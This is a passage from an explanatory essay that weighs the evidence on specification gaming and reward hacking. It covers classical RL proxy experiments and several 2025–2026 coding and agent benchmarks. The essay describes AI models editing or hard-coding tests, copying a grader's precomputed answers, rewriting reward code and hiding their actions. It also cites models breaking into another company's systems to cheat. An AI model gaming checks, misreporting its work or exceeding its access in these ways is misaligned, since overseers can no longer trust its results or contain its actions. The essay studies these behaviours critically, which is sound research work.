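| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The main experiments varied the size of the agents' neural networks. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward, but for five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average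 speed, because most of the cars were already on the highway, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck.

The researchers also varied the length of training, the precision of the agents' actions and the quality of their information, each in one task. In the *Riverraid* test, longer training eventually reduced the true reward when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. The total of five therefore depends partly on what the researchers varied.

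In most of the tasks, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, so checking the correlation beforehand would not have revealed the problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of how this can happen. It treats the reward r as a mixture of the true quality q and an irrelevant feature s:

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how well the reward matches the real goal. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which α is 0.7 and a system gives three kinds of answer.

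| Answer | Share at the start | True quality (q) | Irrelevant feature (s) | Reward (r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 10% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Good | 80% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Flashy | 10% | 0.6 | 1 | 0.72 |

At the start, average quality is 0.79 and the correlation between reward and quality is about 0.86, so a designer who checked would think the reward was an excellent guide. But a system that fully maximizes the reward will give only flashy answers, and average quality will fall to 0.6. This happens because the correlation mostly reflects the difference between poor and good answers, while the optimizer's final choice is between good and flashy ones.

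### What a designed experiment adds

The most useful results in Pan and colleagues' study may be those for the four proxies that did no harm in the main experiments. A catalogue would probably have included the car that stopped on the ramp and left out the *Riverraid* agents that did well under a flawed reward. Because the study reported every proxy, readers can see that the true reward fell for five of the nine. The researchers also chose the proxies before they could know how the agents would respond to them.

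GenProg's history shows the same advantage. Weimer's stories of deleted files don't show how often GenProg cheated. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs. But a repair can pass the tests without being correct, so some of the 55 could have been cases of gaming. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness of Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation System*, by a separate team at MIT (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015), examined whether such patches were correct or only plausible. Nobody could do that with a list of anecdotes, because it would leave out the ordinary patches.

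Pan and colleagues also labelled 74 policies from the traffic and COVID tasks to test methods of detecting gaming, and 38 of them (51%) were problematic. That percentage doesn't measure how often agents game their rewards, because the researchers had built the flawed rewards themselves, one of them labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and they left out the ambiguous policies.

The result of five out of nine has similar limits. Even if the nine proxies were a random sample of flawed rewards, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 21% to 86%. They were not a random sample, and nobody knows how closely they resemble the mistakes designers make by accident. Pan and colleagues also used different learning algorithms for different tasks, so their results can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the environment.

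The researchers also decided what counted as the true reward. In the diabetes task, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was based on treatment cost. Agents with larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk, but the treatment cost more. Pan and colleagues defend this choice by imagining a patient who can't afford the safest treatment, but many people would say the "proxy" was the better goal. Without this case, the true reward fell for four of eight proxies.

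One exploit in the study was unplanned. In *Riverraid*, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so they survived without having to shoot. This is the kind of surprise found in catalogues, and it happened in the one environment where neither proxy had lowered the true reward in the main experiments. It also came from an Atari game, so it adds to an existing cluster.

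In later experiments, such as Booth and colleagues' food-and-water task and the humanoid tests in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the researchers did not make the rewards flawed on purpose. These experiments are better evidence about accidental mistakes than Pan and colleagues' proxies, although each covers a narrow range of tasks.

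## Are the language-model cases of 2025 and 2026 more independent?

The cases involving language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, are largely independent of the classical ones because they don't involve physics engines or Atari scores. They are much less independent of one another because they come from a few benchmarks and a few families of models. Researchers have begun to count honest runs as well as cheating ones, which lets them measure how often models game their tasks.

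The Lego arm flipped its brick because training had rewarded that movement. Most of the new experiments, however, test models that have finished training, so the test score doesn't shape the behaviour. A model that edits a failing test has either carried over a tendency from its earlier training or responded to instructions that made the score seem important.

### From anecdotes to rates

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users did not want.

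| Setting | What counted as gaming |
| --- | --- |
| Customer service | Withholding the feedback link more often from angry customers than from friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Hiding a message that recommends a rival email assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Choosing a wrong answer that the grader is said to favour |
| Multiple choice, choice of action | Choosing a misaligned action because it earns a high reward |
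| Data entry (coding) | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Easy programming problems (coding) | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Hard programming problems (coding) | The same |

Every leading model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest.

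The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first with further training that included reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers. The second model gamed more in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in tasks such as data entry to game them.

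In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer jobs that they could do honestly or by a shortcut. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. It came across the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them, which took two commands instead of about eight.

Gaming rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained mainly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training but then learned mainly from examples, had a rate of 0.6%. On harder versions of the tasks, the two Claude models had rates of 1.8% and 1.2%.

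Thaman then randomised intermediate outputs, checked each step, protected the grading process and restricted access to files. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. A few general measures prevented most of the exploits, which suggests that many had the same causes. This is some evidence against Krakovna's view that patching can't keep up, although Thaman expects better models to find subtler exploits.

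Two other studies used LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming-contest problems. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests so that no program that followed the instructions could pass. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires it to classify 7 as not prime. They told models to follow the instructions, so every pass was a case of gaming. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 2.9% of one set of altered LiveCodeBench problems and 76% of a similar set based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects.

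*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents LiveCodeBench problems, most of them solvable, and let them read and edit the tests. On 145 clear problems, GPT-5 wrote test answers into its program 0.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 2.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro never did, but it improperly edited the test file once. On nine problems whose tests were wrong or rejected some correct answers, the rates of writing in test answers were 44% for GPT-5, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 22% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine problems is a very small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's rate (four of nine) runs from about 14% to 79%.

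In Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, the measure of gaming doesn't require anyone to identify an exploit. Agents built 30 pieces of software, ranging from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. They could see tests of the individual features, but not a second set that used several features together. The gap is

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

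Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was, on average, roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests. The largest gaps between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the software, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

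Unlike the catalogues, these studies also count the occasions when a model could have gamed a task and did not. But the researchers chose or built tasks with loopholes, so we can't infer from their rates how often models game ordinary work. The rates also vary widely. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven leading agents gamed 57.1% of their runs on artificial machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts.

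### How new are the exploits?

Several explanations for the old cases don't apply to the new ones. A physics error can't explain why a model invents the summary of a missing article, and the Atari convention of treating points as the goal can't explain why a model records an invalid sale. Most of the researchers are different too. Thaman works independently, and Zhao and colleagues work at the company Weco AI. There is still some overlap with the large laboratories, since Lindner works at Google DeepMind and Carlini at Anthropic.

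The coding exploits are less original. Gabor and colleagues trace gaming in programming back to GenProg. A language model that edits its tests takes advantage of a weak check, much as GenProg did when it deleted the file of correct output, although the software is completely different.

The cases outside programming are therefore especially useful, because weak unit tests (short automatic checks of one part of a program) can't explain them. Five of the eight settings designed by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues are outside programming. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) takes a related approach by modifying existing text-based environments to include exploits that a program can detect. But there is less evidence from outside programming than from within it, and it comes mostly from researchers who set out to look for gaming.

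### New shared sources

The studies overlap in their tasks. LiveCodeBench supplied all of the problems for Gabor and colleagues, half of the datasets for Zhong and colleagues, and two of the eight settings for Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. The last two teams both had the idea of adding an incorrect test and worked on it separately at about the same time. Both also used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the incorrect tests. If that model tends to write incorrect tests that are unusually easy or hard to exploit, both studies would be affected.

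A flaw in the original problems could also affect all three studies. Gabor and colleagues found flaws in nine of the 154 problems they used. Zhong and colleagues checked their altered SWE-bench tasks against known solutions, but LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions to check against.

The models overlap as well. DeepSeek-V3 is the starting point for Thaman's main comparison and for one of the four pairs that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested. Another pair is two versions of OLMo, an open model. OLMo's developers had trained it on text written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, the second models in two of the other pairs, before the reinforcement learning that the researchers wanted to study. OLMo also showed the smallest increase in gaming, 32%, as we would expect if it had already picked up some of the tendency from those two models.

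Of the five comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning, only those of DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen models are clearly separate. These three are still good evidence, because different companies built the models. If reinforcement learning itself makes models more likely to game, we should expect similar results at every company, so the agreement between them doesn't weaken the evidence.

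A narrower explanation is that the companies trained their models on similar coding problems with similar loopholes. This fits the much larger increase in the coding settings. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not see the leading models' training tasks, so they could not tell how much of the increase came from loopholes that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning it encourages.

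One model may also learn a habit from another's output. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rogero (2026) retells OpenAI's account of how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins too often. A reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to text that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained new models on the resulting text, and they picked up the habit. Specification gaming could spread in the same way.

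Models may also learn about gaming from human writing. The master list has been on the web since 2018, and language models learn from web pages. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that models can generalise from examples of exploits to new types. The researchers trained models on 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 others. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, exploited about 25% of the new cases even when the prompt didn't ask it to. Qwen 3 32B, from Alibaba, exploited fewer than 5%. But worked examples are a much stronger influence than an occasional web page about gaming, so the experiment doesn't show that the catalogues have made models game more.

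Shared sources also affect the statistics. In Thaman's results, all 13 models gamed more often on the harder tasks than on the standard ones. If each model had an independent 50% chance of gaming more, the probability of this result would be 1 in 8,192. But the models come from four companies. If models from the same company always changed in the same direction, the probability would be 1 in 16. The true probability is probably between these two figures.

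Thaman also notes that R1-Zero gamed more than V3 in all four families of tasks. This shows a consistent difference between these two models, but adds little about others. The lowest published rates for individual families also need caution, because some are as low as 0.3%, which seems too low for the number of tasks. Thaman describes ten instances of each six-step family and 35 chains of tasks per model, so a single exploit should amount to more than 1% of a family's results.

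### Do different models make the same errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and the wrong answers are equally popular, we would expect 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies.

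In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are, correcting for the agreement we would expect from accuracy alone, and found that the mistakes become more similar as models improve.

These results make it harder to treat ten language models as ten independent sources of evidence, but they don't measure gaming. Gaming depends on what a model tends to do when it is stuck as well as on what it knows, so two models can make the same mistake about chemistry and still differ in whether they would edit a failing test.

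The direct evidence shows large differences in those tendencies. Zhong and colleagues sorted successful cheating on one set of SWE-bench tasks into four methods: editing the tests, making comparisons always succeed, giving different answers on repeated calls, and recognising particular tests. GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of their cases, which gives a diversity index of at least 2.5. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cases, so their index is at most about 1.6. The models gamed the tasks at fairly similar rates, so this difference would not be visible from the totals alone.

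Goel and colleagues also found that a language model acting as a judge tends to favour models that resemble it. This matters more directly because several studies of gaming use such judges. A judge that shares another model's blind spots might miss the same exploits. Gabor and colleagues reduced this risk by reviewing flagged cases themselves, but they only spot-checked the solutions no detector had flagged.

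### Do more capable models game more?

Rogero collects conflicting answers to this question, including one from Cursor, a company that makes programming software. The table adds results from two other studies.

| Study | Gaming as models become more capable |
| --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | More, except among Claude models |
| Cursor | More, except among GPT models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Less |
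| Gabor and colleagues | Less among Anthropic's reasoning models, with no clear trend over time for all models |
| Thaman | Little relation to success on the tasks |

The last row is calculated from Thaman's published figures. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success rate and gaming rate is only about 0.26. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both succeeded about 88% of the time, but their gaming rates were 0% and 11.8%.

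Much of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. On a test that counts only successful exploits, the gaming rate is roughly how often the model gets stuck, times how often it tries an exploit when stuck, times how often the exploit works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak and a strong model are equally inclined to game, each trying an exploit 20% of the time when stuck. The weak model gets stuck on 60% of solvable tasks, and 30% of its exploits work. The strong model gets stuck on 10%, and 90% of its exploits work.

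| Test | Weak model | Strong model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solvable tasks | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Impossible tasks | 6% | 18% |

The weak model games solvable tasks more often than the strong model because it gets stuck more often. On impossible tasks both models are always stuck, and the strong model games more because it is better at making exploits work. Zhong and colleagues used impossible tasks, so their results partly measure skill at cheating.

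Zhao and colleagues' measure has the opposite problem, because an honest but buggy program can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. They argue correctly that a program that meets the specification should pass both sets, but a program can fail to meet it without gaming. Gabor and colleagues examined 14 solutions that passed the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were gaming, three used rough shortcuts that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Models that are weaker at programming make more honest mistakes, so they would have larger gaps between visible and hidden test results even if no model gamed.

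As models improve, they also solve more of a fixed benchmark's problems honestly and have fewer occasions to cheat, so Gabor and colleagues could not rule out that gaming had moved to harder tasks. The harder versions of Thaman's tasks show how this might happen. Gaming increased in every model when the typical honest solution needed 23 commands instead of 12.

GPT-5's rate of gaming varies widely with the test. Zhong and colleagues measured rates of 76% and 2.9%, Gabor and colleagues measured 0.7% and 44%, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found gaming in 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. Results differ even between the two studies that used LiveCodeBench. With a full set of tools, GPT-5 almost never cheated on Zhong and colleagues' altered problems, but it cheated on four of Gabor and colleagues' nine flawed ones. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to write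 in a correct answer that differs from their own than one that is plainly wrong.

The wording of the instructions also affects how often models game a task, though not consistently. On one set of impossible problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. In *BAITBENCH*, instructions that drew attention to valid methods reduced gaming by only 6.2 percentage points. In a METR result reproduced by Rogero, a model still cheated 80% of the time when asked not to cheat, and 95% of the time when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. A single gaming rate for "language models" would therefore mean very little.

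### What happens when people combine the evidence

Large collections can make the evidence look more plentiful than it is. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines parts of eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows for testing programs that detect gaming. Two multiple-choice datasets supply 72% of the rows, and the diversity index by source is about 3.3.

Most of the rows don't record gaming by any system. The multiple-choice rows contain answer options that came with the original questions, not choices a model made. The other datasets include many honest responses, because a detector needs examples of both honesty and gaming. In six of the eleven datasets, researchers deliberately elicited the gaming, through prompts or other means. These features are acceptable in a benchmark for detectors, but citing the collection as 92,761 cases of gaming would be a serious mistake.

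The sources also overlap with the studies above. Nishimura-Gasparian helped create one of the two multiple-choice datasets and adapted the 2026 study's two multiple-choice settings from the same earlier work. Zhong and Raghunathan helped create another source, Terminal Wrench, which contains 3,632 exploits from 331 environments, or about eleven per environment.

Quan and colleagues kept identical prompts from appearing in both the training and test data, but they did not check for paraphrased prompts. Their training results roughly indicate how much the sources have in common. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a random example of gaming as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. A detector trained on open-ended examples scored 0.997 on similar examples but only 0.445 on multiple-choice ones. The two kinds of data are clearly not duplicates, but the underlying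 exploits could still be the same, because the detector may have learned quirks of particular datasets instead of anything general about gaming.

Reports from ordinary users have other weaknesses. The 3,607 complaints in the Reward Hacking in the Wild collection came from GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X between January 2025 and June 2026, according to *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (2026). A language model sorted them into fourteen categories and rated their severity, but the collection does not establish that every report is genuine. The article calls the patterns "too consistent to dismiss", but their consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because one model sorted all the reports and their writers may have read one another's complaints.

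Several reports can also describe the same incident. One person may file a bug report on GitHub and complain about the same failure on X. A famous incident produces even more accounts. Rogero cites three accounts of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on tests.

METR keeps a much shorter list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which has 44 entries. In 25 of them, an agent both went beyond its task and tried to hide what it had done. A shorter list is easier to check, but neither collection records how many tasks went well. Rogero describes a study by the research organisation Transluce that gives a rate, because it examined transcripts of real coding sessions. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases of agents overstating their success or weakening the checks on their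 work, though those categories are broader than specification gaming.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the quality of 19 studies. They judged reward hacking "weakly plausible", a label that describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. That judgement rests on two studies. One is the experiment in which models cheated at chess. In the other, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that progressed from simple forms of gaming to more blatant ones. In fewer than 1% of trials, the models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their reward.

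The two studies used different tasks and methods, and Uuk and colleagues call them independent. But both teams were looking for gaming and used artificial conditions that made it easier to find. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, before the benchmarks described above appeared.

Adding the newer studies might not change the judgement. Under Uuk and colleagues' rules, a property can be rated "highly plausible" only if at least one study meets a higher standard of quality, so ten more studies with the same weaknesses would leave the rating the same. This keeps repeated weak evidence from counting as strong evidence, but it also gives no extra weight to imperfect studies whose weaknesses differ.

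Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and they acknowledge that this probably favours striking positive results. They argue that the bias makes their cautious conclusion safer, because even studies selected this way supported only a weak judgement. That is a reasonable defence of their caution, but estimating how common gaming is also requires less striking results. For example, before the fine-tuning experiment, EleutherAI's researchers tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with deliberately exploitable coding problems. The models learned to game very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.
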